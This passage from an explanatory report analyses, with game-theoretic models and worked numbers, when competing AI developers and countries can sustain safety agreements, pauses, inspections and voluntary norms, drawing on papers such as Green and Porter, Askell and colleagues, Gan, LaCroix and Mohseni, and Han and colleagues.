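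Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China jointly back a single leading laboratory, which would avoid the question of who goes first. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the balance of power between the two countries would survive if both obtained transformative AI at the same time. Sharing a laboratory would be like sharing a car, and the two countries would need to trust each other far more than strangers at a merge do.

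A short waiting period comes closest to removing the gain from each breach. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training a new leading model, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. A developer that skipped one 14-day wait would get no more than about two weeks ahead of a rival that observed it, compared with as much as three months under the longer limit. But the shorter wait also gives researchers less time to find faults, and small gains can add up. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to reach a much higher level of capability. A developer that skipped all six waits could then gain 12 weeks.

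A more basic problem is that a turn order would not protect the public from careless developers. Drivers need one because only one car at a time can pass through the bottleneck, whereas several developers can release dangerous systems on the same day. Developers need a rule about how careful to be before going ahead, and it has to apply to all of them at once.

### The safety car

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the lull in AI development in August 2026 to a caution period in Formula 1, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. Siegler called the comparison imperfect, mainly because developers had no formal agreement to slow down.

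A safety car works because race officials can see every competitor and penalise or exclude anyone who cheats. They also decide when the caution period starts and ends. Anthropic says that a credible pause in AI would likewise need a trigger, a condition for lifting it and someone to adjudicate. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could watch developers and report on them, but couldn't order anyone to slow down. Every racing team also has to accept the rules before it can enter, whereas a new AI developer can join the race at any point.

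A slowdown could also make the race more dangerous once it resumes. Behind a safety car, the cars stay in order but bunch up, so the leader loses most of its lead. In the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a slowdown that cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent.

The race could become closer if a slowdown held back only the most advanced developers and the rest caught up. But if the leading developers used the time to halve how much safety work slows them down, and everyone adopted the faster methods, that would cancel out the effect of the closer race. Amodei expects an extra year or two of safety research to reduce the risk greatly. Judging by the model, the benefit would depend partly on how much closer the race had become in the meantime.

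### What the comparison is good for

Merging traffic helps explain how people who mean no harm can leave everyone worse off, and why one courteous driver can't fix this alone. It also shows why it helps to find out which rule people are following before accusing them of cutting in. Anyone designing an agreement could learn from the zipper merge how to make cheating easy to see and barely worthwhile.

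The way drivers merge doesn't show how likely AI developers are to cooperate. Drivers take turns when little is at stake and someone else has painted the lanes, so their success doesn't mean that developers will find a safe pace without enforcement. Queue jumping doesn't prove that a race is inevitable either, because developers can negotiate and inspect each other. The comparison also makes giving way seem like a small courtesy, but a developer that slows down alone could lose the business.

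## When is cooperation between a few repeated rivals stable?

If the two developers in the payoff table competed only once, each would do better by releasing early. But AI developers release one model after another, and a developer that skips its tests today may face a rival that skips them next time. That threat can keep both testing if they care enough about later rounds, notice skipped tests quickly and expect the race to go on.

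### What cheating costs

Suppose both developers have been testing, which gives each 3 per round. Each will keep testing until the other releases early, and will then release early in every later round. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Game Theory* calls this a grim or "non-forgiving" trigger strategy.

A developer that cheats gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round. It gains 2 now and loses 2 in each round after that. How heavily the later losses weigh depends on the discount factor, δ, which says how much the next round counts relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 when it comes one round later and 8.1 when it comes two rounds later. Testing for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Testing is at least as good when

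δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A bigger temptation calls for more patience. If releasing alone paid 9 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.75.

### Slow detection and a decisive finish

This calculation assumes that the rival notices the breach before the next round. If it takes k rounds to notice, the cheat collects 5 in each of them, and cooperation holds only if

δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

With k = 4, δ must be at least 0.84.

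The race may also end before the punishment arrives. Suppose that in each round one developer wins outright with probability q, after which past conduct no longer matters. The next round then happens with probability 1 − q, so each developer should discount it by a factor of δ(1 − q) instead of δ. If δ is 0.9 and q is 0.5, this factor is 0.45, and cooperation breaks down even if each developer notices cheating immediately.

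Slow detection and a decisive finish make each other worse, as the table shows.

| Rounds before the rival notices | Discount factor needed | Highest tolerable chance of a decisive finish per round, if δ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 1% |
| 8 | 0.92 | None |

Ordinary impatience is a much smaller problem. If a company values next year's profit at 90 percent of this year's, cheating wouldn't pay even if it stayed hidden for six years. If there is also a 50 percent chance each year that the race ends, cheating pays if it stays hidden for more than about ten months.

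These figures still overstate how stable cooperation is, because they assume that cheating doesn't affect who wins. Suppose the winner gets a prize of 40, and a developer that cheats in the deciding round raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. With δ at 0.9 and detection after one round, the highest chance of a decisive finish at which cooperation remains stable drops from 44 to about 24 percent.

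A firm that cheats has no time to gain from it if its rival reacts instantly. Fudenberg and Koh model this case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each firm sees the other's speed at every moment. They find that two firms can keep to a safe pace forever if and only if both prefer this to racing forever. This holds unless the danger is so great that a firm would slow down even if its rival kept racing.

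### A known last round

Suppose both developers know that round 10 is the last. Neither can punish the other afterwards, so both release early in round 10. Since that will happen whatever they do in round 9, they have no reason to hold back then either. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to the start. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter on Northwestern University's website, concludes that both players defect at every stage. This holds for any number of rounds, as long as both players know the number.

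An uncertain ending avoids this. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of stopping after each one, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.8. Uncertainty about when or whether the AI race will end may therefore help developers cooperate. If they all came to believe that a particular generation of models would decide the race, cooperation could break down well before that generation arrived.

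The unravelling depends on the last round being a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, both developers can sensibly test in the last round too, so earlier cooperation doesn't have to collapse.

### Many possible agreements

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a simple version. It starts from a Nash equilibrium of the one-off game, such as both developers releasing early. If another set of choices gives every player more, players who care enough about the future can keep to those choices in every round, because any deviation would return them all to the worse outcome for ever. *Repeated games* (2005), a University of Helsinki lecture, gives a broader version for the prisoner's dilemma. Players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in which both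 get more than if both always defected.

Cooperation is therefore one of many possible outcomes. It is always an equilibrium for both developers to release early in every round. An unequal agreement can also last. Suppose B tests in every round and A tests only in every other round. A's payoff then averages 4 and B's averages 1.5. B accepts this because a permanent race would give it only 1. The agreement holds if δ is at least about 0.84. The theorem does not show which agreement two developers will reach, or whether they will reach one.

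The agreement that pays developers best may not be the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns to run ahead of safety research than by both keeping pace with it. This requires profits to grow quickly enough during a firm's turn to outweigh both the delay and the danger. Such cooperation would benefit the firms while putting the public at greater risk.

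### Punishment that hurts the punisher

When one developer races to punish the other, its own payoff also falls from 3 to 1. After a breach, both would gain by forgetting it and cooperating again, but a developer that expects to be forgiven has less reason to cooperate in the first place.

The threat is still credible in the narrow sense that racing is the best reply to a rival that races. This requires a rule under which both developers race after a breach. *Repeated games* points out that a plan in which the victim punishes while the cheat resumes cooperating isn't credible, because the cheat would do better by racing too.

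Shorter punishments do less harm. With the payoffs in the table, two rounds of racing followed by a return to testing deter cheating if δ is at least 0.62, and three rounds do so if δ is at least 0.54. A single round is never enough, because the cheat gains 2 now and loses only 2 later. Askell and colleagues add that some forgiveness can stop a mistake or misunderstanding from setting off a spiral of distrust.

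Punishing a rival by racing may be dangerous as well as unprofitable. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI development. If inspectors catch one secretly advancing, the other can restart its own programme or keep waiting. Restarting gives it a chance to share control of the technology, but a race between two countries is riskier than one country advancing alone. In Gan's main example, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6, so the threat to restart is believable.

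Gan also tries a scenario in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The wronged country would rather keep waiting than race, so no amount of inspection can deter cheating. After about six months of safety research during the pause, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement remains workable only until a little after month 10. Extreme danger gives both countries a strong reason to want an agreement, but it also makes it harder for either to enforce one by threatening to race.

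### Punishment when nobody cheated

So far, we have assumed that a developer that sees a breach can be sure it was one. In practice, it might have to judge from a rival's release dates, hiring or published test results, and these can make an honest rival look suspicious.

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) study a cartel whose firms have agreed to limit output to keep the price high but cannot see how much the others produce. The firms see only the market price, which falls if someone produces too much but also if demand is weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competitive output for a fixed time, then limit output again.

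In this equilibrium, no firm ever cheats, but punishments still happen because demand is sometimes weak. The firms know that weak demand is the reason, but they carry out the punishment anyway, because each firm would start producing too much if a low price had no consequences.

In Green and Porter's illustration, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks, and each punishment lasts ten weeks, so the cartel has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in price wars. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway freight cartel in the 1880s. Green and Porter regard the railways as a likely example of their theory, though they acknowledge that its assumptions are restrictive.

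The payoff table can produce the same pattern. Suppose δ is 0.9 and both developers can see an alarm that goes off after 10 percent of rounds in which both test and 80 percent of rounds in which one cheats. Two rounds of racing after each alarm are just enough to deter cheating, so two developers who never cheat would still race about a sixth of the time. If the alarm went off after only 50 percent of rounds in which one cheated, they would need five rounds of racing after each alarm and would race a third of the time. If it went off after 40 percent of rounds in which one cheated and 20 percent of rounds in which both tested, even permanent racing would not deter cheating.

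Green and Porter also note that a cartel may do better by producing slightly more than a monopolist would. This reduces the temptation to cheat, so the firms need fewer and shorter price wars. Developers with poor information about each other might likewise be able to maintain a modest safety standard but not a demanding one.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Green and Porter assume a stable industry in which firms can't single out a suspect, whereas AI changes quickly, and developers could refuse to share research with one rival without starting a general race. But firms can go back to their old prices after a price war, while a ten-week race could leave behind dangerous models that nobody would otherwise have built.

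### Five things that make cooperation easier

Developers can also change the payoffs themselves. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more attractive, and set them out for a single encounter. Let a be a developer's payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. Let p be the probability it assigns to the other cooperating. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

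pa + (1 − p)b ≥ pc + (1 − p)d.

In the original table, this becomes 3p ≥ 4p + 1, which is never true. In the assurance game, where cheating alone gives 2 instead of 5, p has to be at least 0.5.

The table below starts from this easier game and changes one payoff at a time by half a unit. The examples come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short summary of the paper.

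| Factor | Change | Example | Trust needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Developers publish their safety commitments and work together on safety benchmarks | 0.50, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | a rises from 3 to 3.5 | Good early norms prevent failures and misuse | 0.40 |
| Low exposure | b rises from 0 to 0.5 | Electronics makers must use lead-free solder to sell in the EU, so a rival that ignores the rule does them little harm | 0.33 |
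| Low advantage | c falls from 2 to 1.5 | A company that departs from the USB standard makes a plug that doesn't fit most devices | 0.40 |
| Shared downside | d falls from 1 to 0.5 | One company's failure damages public trust in the whole industry | 0.33 |

Making the shared downside worse helps only up to a point. If the payoff when both defect (d) falls below the payoff for cooperating while the rival defects (b), a developer that expects its rival to defect does better by cooperating. If the temptation to cheat is also strong enough, the game becomes chicken, in which a developer that trusts its rival to cooperate has more reason to cheat. Askell and colleagues make an exception for games of this kind.

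Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can look more like a stag hunt, because the prospect of future cooperation raises a and the threat of retaliation lowers c. Suppose each developer chooses between the grim trigger and always releasing early. With the original payoffs and a δ of 0.9, the totals over the whole game are 30 for a, 9 for b, 14 for c and 10 for d. Using the grim trigger is then worthwhile for a developer that sees at least a 6 percent chance that its rival is using it too. If δ is 0.6, that chance must be at least 50 percent. Developers who expect to meet many more times can therefore start cooperating with very little trust.

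### Four strategies

Askell and colleagues propose four ways for the industry to strengthen these factors. They connect the first to the payoffs, and the table's other connections follow from the examples in OpenAI's summary.

| Strategy | What it involves | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Promote accurate beliefs | Correcting the ideas that safety risks don't matter or that rivals' interests are more opposed than they are, and making shared concerns widely known | Trust, and all four payoffs as developers perceive them |
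| Collaborate on research and engineering | Working together on problems such as how to verify what an AI system can do | Trust and shared upside, and also low advantage if precautions become cheaper |
| Open development to oversight | Publishing codes of conduct, explaining decisions about publication and letting outsiders examine systems where security allows | Trust |
| Reward high standards | Praising developers that meet standards, criticising those that don't, and supporting legal and economic incentives | Low advantage, and also low exposure if only products that meet the standard can be sold |

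In the original one-off game, more trust can't help until the payoff for cheating alone (5) drops below the payoff for joint testing (3), or the payoff for joint testing rises above it. Rewards for high standards, especially ones backed by law, seem the most direct way to close a gap of that size.

In a repeated race, oversight can also help sustain cooperation by exposing breaches sooner, a benefit not listed separately among the five factors. If outsiders can spot a breach after one round instead of four, the minimum discount factor needed for cooperation falls from 0.84 to 0.5.

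### Knowing what rivals do and what they can build

Developers help each other catch cheating sooner by showing that they are running the tests they promised. But showing rivals how capable their newest systems are may lead those rivals to take more risks, as in some of the earlier models of racing.

The distinction no longer holds if the agreement limits capabilities. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm cheats by building more capable models than the agreed pace allows, so its rival has to learn about those models to detect the breach. Fudenberg and Koh work out how long a firm could hide its models without making cheating worthwhile. This delay has to be shorter when running ahead is less dangerous. In the example where safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, with a discount rate of 3, their formula gives a longest safe delay of 0.09 units of time if disasters arrive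 at a rate of 0.6 per unit, 0.2 units at a rate of 0.7 and 0.6 units at a rate of 0.9. At rates of 1 or more, the firms can keep to the safe pace however long the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a developer could shorten the delay. In principle, an evaluator could tell rivals only whether the developer was within the agreed limit, without revealing exactly how far ahead or behind it was.

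Faster news about conduct doesn't always help either. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said, "I would prefer that." In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why firms with these preferences might still fail to stop. In their model, each firm decides when to stop for good, and its rival finds out after a random delay. A firm also can't be sure that its rival is the kind that would ever stop.

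In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational and would stop under the right conditions. If news of a stop takes 2.5 units of time on average, two rational firms can agree to stop at the same moment. If the news takes 1 unit, each firm loses little by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops and they race until disaster strikes. If the news takes half a unit, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon.

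This trap exists only when trust is very low. In the same example, it disappears if each firm thinks there is more than about a 12 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive, racing for ever is a possible equilibrium even for firms that are certain of each other's rationality. So in the model, making conduct easier to observe usually helps, but a partial improvement could backfire between rivals who barely trust each other.

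### A theorem about AI cooperation

In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) models AI developers who choose at each step whether to cooperate, how much computing power to use and whether to share what they learn. Sharing adds to a common pool of knowledge. According to Young's theorem, full cooperation and sharing can be an equilibrium if the pool grows fast enough, verification is affordable and punishment is severe enough.

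The theorem is of limited use because it assumes away the problem it is meant to solve. By the definitions in Young's proof sketch, the conditions on the pool and on punishment together guarantee that cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting, so developers have no temptation to cheat. The equations for progress and payoffs also depend on sharing, spending and audits, but not on the choice between cooperating and defecting.

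The proof sketch also relies on a folk theorem for players who can see everything, although Young assumes that an audit catches a defector 80 percent of the time. The sketch gives two conflicting conditions for the discount factor. With the payoffs in the table, one sets the threshold at the usual 0.5. The other counts only a single round of punishment, which raises the threshold to 1, a value no developer could meet.

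Imperfect audits don't rule out cooperation. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability h in each round and never accuse an honest developer. With the table's payoffs and permanent punishment, cooperation holds when

δ ≥ 1/(1 + h).

If inspectors audit everyone in every round and catch 80 percent of cheats, δ must be at least 0.56. If they audit each developer in only one round in four, on average, δ must be at least 0.83.

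Young's choice of punishment is more promising. Within 72 hours, developers that broke the rules would lose access to shared model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Shutting out one developer would harm the others less than a general race would. But in Young's equations, everyone benefits from the common pool, and only a small extra benefit depends on sharing, so the threat of exclusion would be weak. Sharing weights would also help every member build more capable systems, which could increase the danger.

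### How long an agreement can last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan treats detection more carefully. A leading country and a follower six months behind have both paused capability research, and both pay for inspections. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly resumes research gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if inspectors find out in time, the other country resumes too and both get 1.0.

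A country can therefore comply and get 2.5, or cheat and get 3.2 if inspectors don't catch it in time and 1.0 if they do. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. With the payoffs in the original table, the chance would have to be 50 percent. Inspections can deter cheating even if they would miss most of it, but the other country is then badly exposed if someone cheats anyway.

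The time available to catch a cheat shrinks during a pause. The supply of computing power keeps growing, so a follower that cheats later can catch up with the leader faster. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than 6 if it cheated after two years. Inspectors therefore have to find breaches sooner, which costs more. In Gan's example, inspections cost more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

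Rivals with equal computing power have less time. A follower that is still six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months. Inspections then have to be about 2.7 times as intensive, and an agreement can't begin unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Countries can gain time by also committing to equal, verified safety research, which makes the agreement more valuable to both. In the main example, this extends the limit from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

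Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The deadline also depends on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final level of capability first. If only that final level mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

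## When does a safety norm spread among many developers, and when does it collapse?

A few rivals who meet repeatedly can hold each other to an agreement by threatening to retaliate. Threats work less well among hundreds of companies and research groups, most of which never deal with each other, but these developers can still see who is doing well and copy them. Evolutionary game theory studies which mix of strategies a population settles into when strategies that earn more attract imitators.

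In one common version, a player compares its payoff with that of another player picked at random. It copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λg)), where g is how much more the other earns and λ is how strongly players respond to the difference. If λ is 5, a player has a 62 percent chance of copying someone who earns 0.1 more and a 38 percent chance of copying someone who earns 0.1 less. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random.

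### The critical share

LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, used this approach to study when AI researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines. One survey had found 84 sets of such guidelines, which had no effective means of enforcement.

In their model, 100 researchers work in groups of size N. Each starts with an endowment of 1 and can pay a cost, c, to follow the norm. If too few members of a group cooperate, then with probability r everyone in it loses a fraction m of their endowment. Cooperators pay c whether or not the group succeeds, so cooperating is worthwhile only for someone who might tip the group from failure to success:

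rm × (chance that the group is exactly one cooperator short) > c.

Only the product of r and m matters, so a certain loss of half the endowment has the same effect as a 50 percent chance of losing all of it.

Suppose rm is 0.5 and at least half of a group must cooperate, as in some of LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, and suppose c is 0.1. A group of five then needs three cooperators, so a member's choice decides the outcome only if exactly two of the other four cooperate. If half of all researchers cooperate, the chance of this is 37.5 percent. Cooperating then reduces a member's expected loss by about 0.19, which is more than the 0.1 the member gives up, so the norm spreads. If only a tenth of researchers cooperate, the chance is about 5 percent and the reduction is about 0.02, so the norm dies out.

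If fewer than 24 percent of researchers cooperate, defectors earn more and others imitate them until almost nobody follows the norm. Above that share, cooperation spreads until it reaches 76 percent. At that point most groups would succeed without another cooperator, so joining in brings no further gain.

The norm is easier to start when precautions are less burdensome. If c is 0.05, the critical share falls from 24 to 15 percent. If researchers instead think the danger is half as great, so that rm is 0.25, cooperation can't spread from any starting point. The norm is also harder to start if four of the five members have to cooperate, because the critical share then rises to 45 percent.

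A norm can collapse even after it passes the critical share, because random changes of strategy can bring the population back below it. LaCroix and Mohseni found cases in which a mix of cooperators and defectors was stable against small disturbances, yet the population spent most of its time near universal defection.

### Why small groups do better

The table below keeps the cost at 0.1, rm at 0.5 and the required share at one half.

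| Group size | Cooperators needed | Norm dies out below | Share cooperating if it survives | Groups that then succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | No lower limit | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | 3 | 24% | 76% | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| 20 | 10 | Always dies out | – | – |

In a large group, one more cooperator is unlikely to change the outcome. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend agreements within small, independent groups, such as laboratories or professional bodies, whose success others can copy. They suggest that UNESCO, which has 193 member states, could set general principles and let each state work out the details.

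This advice depends on each group suffering only from its own failures. That may be true of damage to a laboratory's reputation, but a catastrophe caused by one AI developer could harm all the others. Dividing the industry into groups of five wouldn't then give anyone more influence over the outcome, because a careful group could still suffer from another's carelessness.

### Sensible proposals that fail together

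LaCroix and Mohseni also warn that combining many proposals may make them less likely to succeed. A researcher who would accept either of two rules might refuse a package containing both, and someone who objects to one rule has to reject both. They suggest letting people sign up to single policies and adding more later.

They did not simulate packages, but their payoffs show when the warning applies. Suppose a second rule also costs 0.1 and does nothing more to prevent the loss. The package then costs 0.2 and can't spread at all in groups of five, although the first rule alone could. If the second rule instead prevents a separate, equally large loss, the costs and benefits both double, and the critical share stays at 24 percent. So a long list of precautions isn't necessarily a problem, but adding costly rules that prevent little harm can keep the useful ones from spreading.

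Researchers in the model respond to the danger they perceive, so LaCroix and Mohseni argue that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it. Another group of modellers has studied the possible harms of too much caution.

### Safe and unsafe developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race in which developers copy whichever approach earns the most. Two developers compete for a prize, B, which takes W rounds of work to win. A safe developer pays for precautions in every round. An unsafe one skips them and works s times as fast, but has a chance p of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. Developers also share a smaller benefit in each round, which matters little if the prize is large and close.

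When the prize is close, an unsafe developer always beats a safe one. The table below uses s = 1.5 and gives payoffs as multiples of what each of two safe developers earns per round. A safe developer facing an unsafe one gets almost nothing.

| Chance of disaster (p) | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | What spreads | What pays developers best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Unsafe | Both unsafe |
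| 60% | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Unsafe | Both safe |
| 90% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Safe | Both safe |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent in this example. But if the population starts evenly divided, safe conduct takes over only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between these boundaries the dilemma zone. In it, developers copy unsafe conduct even though they would all earn more if they were all safe. A greater speed advantage moves the zone towards higher risks. If unsafe developers work three times as fast, it runs from 67 to 89 percent.

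The dilemma zone contains two games. In the example, when the chance of disaster is 67 percent or less, developers in this zone face a prisoner's dilemma, and safe conduct can't spread no matter how many have already adopted it. Above 67 percent, they face an assurance game, in which safe conduct spreads only if a critical share of developers are already safe. That share falls as the chance of disaster rises, from 82 percent of developers at a 70 percent chance to 43 percent at an 80 percent chance and 18 percent at a 90 percent chance.

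With five developers in each race instead of two, the top of the dilemma zone rises from 78 to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins the race.

### When forcing safety does harm

Han and colleagues find that a safety rule leaves developers worse off when the risk of disaster is below the dilemma zone. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, forcing both developers to be safe would cut their payoffs from 1.2 to 1. At 60 percent, it would raise them from 0.6 to 1. They conclude that regulators need to know how risky and how fast a race is before deciding whether to restrain it.

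The principle is reasonable, but the 33 percent boundary depends on how much speed is worth in the model. Earnings are measured per round, so a developer that finishes in two thirds of the time earns 50 percent more per round from the same prize. If finishing early made the prize worth only 5 percent more, the developers as a group would be better off with safety whenever the chance of disaster was above 5 percent. The dilemma zone would then run from 5 to 68 percent.

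The model also leaves out harm to the public. Han and colleagues tried spreading the damage to the other developer in the race, but this made little difference when the prize was close, because a safe developer beaten by an unsafe one had little left to lose. Harm to outsiders would matter much more. If each developer's disaster also did 10 units of harm to outsiders, on the table's scale, then counting that harm would make safety the better choice when the chance of disaster was above about 4 percent, instead of 33 percent.

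Han and colleagues also model races in which the prize is distant and the benefits earned along the way matter most. Some developers in the model start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. In one setting, where unsafe developers have no chance of being caught by regulators, this strategy spreads if the chance of disaster is above 25 percent. Yet two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones until that chance reaches 50 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, then, the strategy spreads even though developers would earn more if they were all unsafe. Han and colleagues therefore say that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

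That advice depends on a doubtful assumption in the paper's formulas that a developer that turns unsafe in response to its rival bears none of the risk of disaster. If it bore the same risk as its rival, the 25 percent boundary would rise to 50 percent, and there would be no excess caution to correct.

### Pledges that only bind those who make them

Regulators often can't tell how dangerous a technology is until it is widely used, and by then it may be too late to change course. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines a rule meant to work without this knowledge. Two developers can promise each other to act safely, and if one breaks the promise, its partner or an outside institution may punish it. A developer that made no promise is free to take risks.

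When the risk is low, most developers in the model decline to promise safe conduct and move quickly. At intermediate risk, the most successful developers make the promise and punish partners who break theirs. They also race against anyone who refuses to promise, so refusing brings no advantage. When the risk is high, developers act safely without a promise. If developers instead punish all unsafe conduct, they discourage useful risk-taking at low risk, provided punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little.

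The punishments in these simulations are severe. In one case, a cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer, while the developer that punishes it loses only 0.3. When the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat, some developers break their promises. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation might help, but few penalties available to a private company would slow a rival by two thirds.

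The model covers promises between two developers. In a larger race, one developer's refusal to make a promise could lead the others to abandon theirs. Allowing developers to take risks openly also does little to help outsiders, who may suffer from a disaster whether or not the developer promised to prevent it.

### Unequal developers

In the models so far, any developer is equally likely to copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) instead places developers in networks where some have much more influence than others, which is closer to how real firms and researchers are connected.

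In such a network, the critical share depends on which developers cooperate as well as how many do. Suppose nine small developers all copy one large one. If the large developer adopts a precaution, the other nine may follow, but if only three small developers adopt it, they may soon abandon it. This influence also makes the norm fragile, because the large developer can end it by dropping the precaution.

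### Who makes the regulators do their job?

Most of these models take punishment as given. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) makes regulators players too, with their own costs. Users decide whether to trust and use an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Within each group, players copy the most successful members.

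In the basic version of the model, a regulator receives the same funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so it always does better by cutting corners. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety, however severe the official penalty is.

Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps, but the rewards shrink as fewer unsafe developers remain to be caught. Suppose all users trust the system, enforcement costs a regulator 0.5, and catching an unsafe developer earns the regulator 2, net of the cost of punishment. The regulator then gains from enforcement only while more than a quarter of developers are unsafe. Below that share, regulators enforce less and unsafe conduct becomes worthwhile again.

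*Both eyes open* (2023) compares this kind of bounty with an advance payment to every regulator, which the government can take back if it discovers wrongdoing at a company that regulator oversees. Such a payment doesn't stop when companies behave well. But someone else has to monitor the companies, or the government won't know when to take the money back.

Alalawi and colleagues found another solution, in which users trust AI systems only if the regulator has a good reputation. Suppose a regulator receives 2 in funding when people use the system, and enforcement still costs 0.5. If developers already act safely, regulators keep enforcing the rules as long as more than a quarter of users base their trust on the regulator's reputation and the rest don't use the system. The model assumes that users know how well a regulator has performed, which most people would find hard to judge.

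More recent papers study how users check the companies themselves. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal repeatedly with the same AI company. It supports the argument that companies should be open about their systems and how they develop them, because they can otherwise gradually shift more risk onto users. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) applies a similar three-way model to false information, in which companies choose whether to generate it and users choose whether to rely on it.

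### A few planners instead of many imitators

The few leading AI developers plan ahead and negotiate, unlike the 100 imitators in LaCroix and Mohseni's model. They also respond to their position in the race, as players did in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Imitation probably describes smaller companies and research groups better than it describes these leaders. There are hundreds of AI races, with goals ranging from digital marketing to military hardware, according to The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes, however, that existing models mostly concern winner-takes-all races.

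A safety norm could survive even in a large group if the members agreed in advance who would cooperate. In the model, a norm dies out in groups of 20 because members can't tell whether their own contribution will matter. If 20 developers could agree on which ten would cooperate, each of the ten would know that leaving would make the group fail. A developer that left would risk 0.5 to save 0.1, so all ten would stay, and the other ten would benefit without contributing. The developers could arrange this with a pledge that takes effect only after ten of them have signed it, so nobody would have to be careful alone while waiting for a critical share to build up. Some treaties work this way, taking effect only after enough countries have ratified them.

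Imitation is also a poor way to learn about rare disasters. Developers in the models compare average payoffs, which include the risk of disaster, but real developers see only what has happened so far. If skipping precautions has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, ten developers who skip them have a 60 percent chance of all avoiding one. Others would then see ten successes and copy them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists the effect of scandals and well-publicised failures on developers' incentives as an open question. A disaster could make developers more careful, but only if enough of them survived to learn from it.

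A safety norm still needs a critical share of adopters to spread when developers plan instead of imitating each other, because in an assurance game a planner cooperates only if it expects enough others to. The advice to make precautions cheaper and to give enforcers a reason to enforce also still holds. Forcing safety can do more harm than good when the danger is small, but these models don't show how small it has to be, because their thresholds depend on the value of speed and leave out harm to the public. The case for small groups is even weaker for the most dangerous systems, since developers can't choose how far a disaster spreads.

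## Do people cooperate in experiments and simulated races?

In theory, whether rivals cooperate depends on the payoffs, on trust and on the chance of meeting again. Researchers can change these one at a time in experiments and count how many people cooperate. Most experiments use students and small sums of money, but in a few recent ones people or language models play a simulated AI race.

### Repeated games in the laboratory

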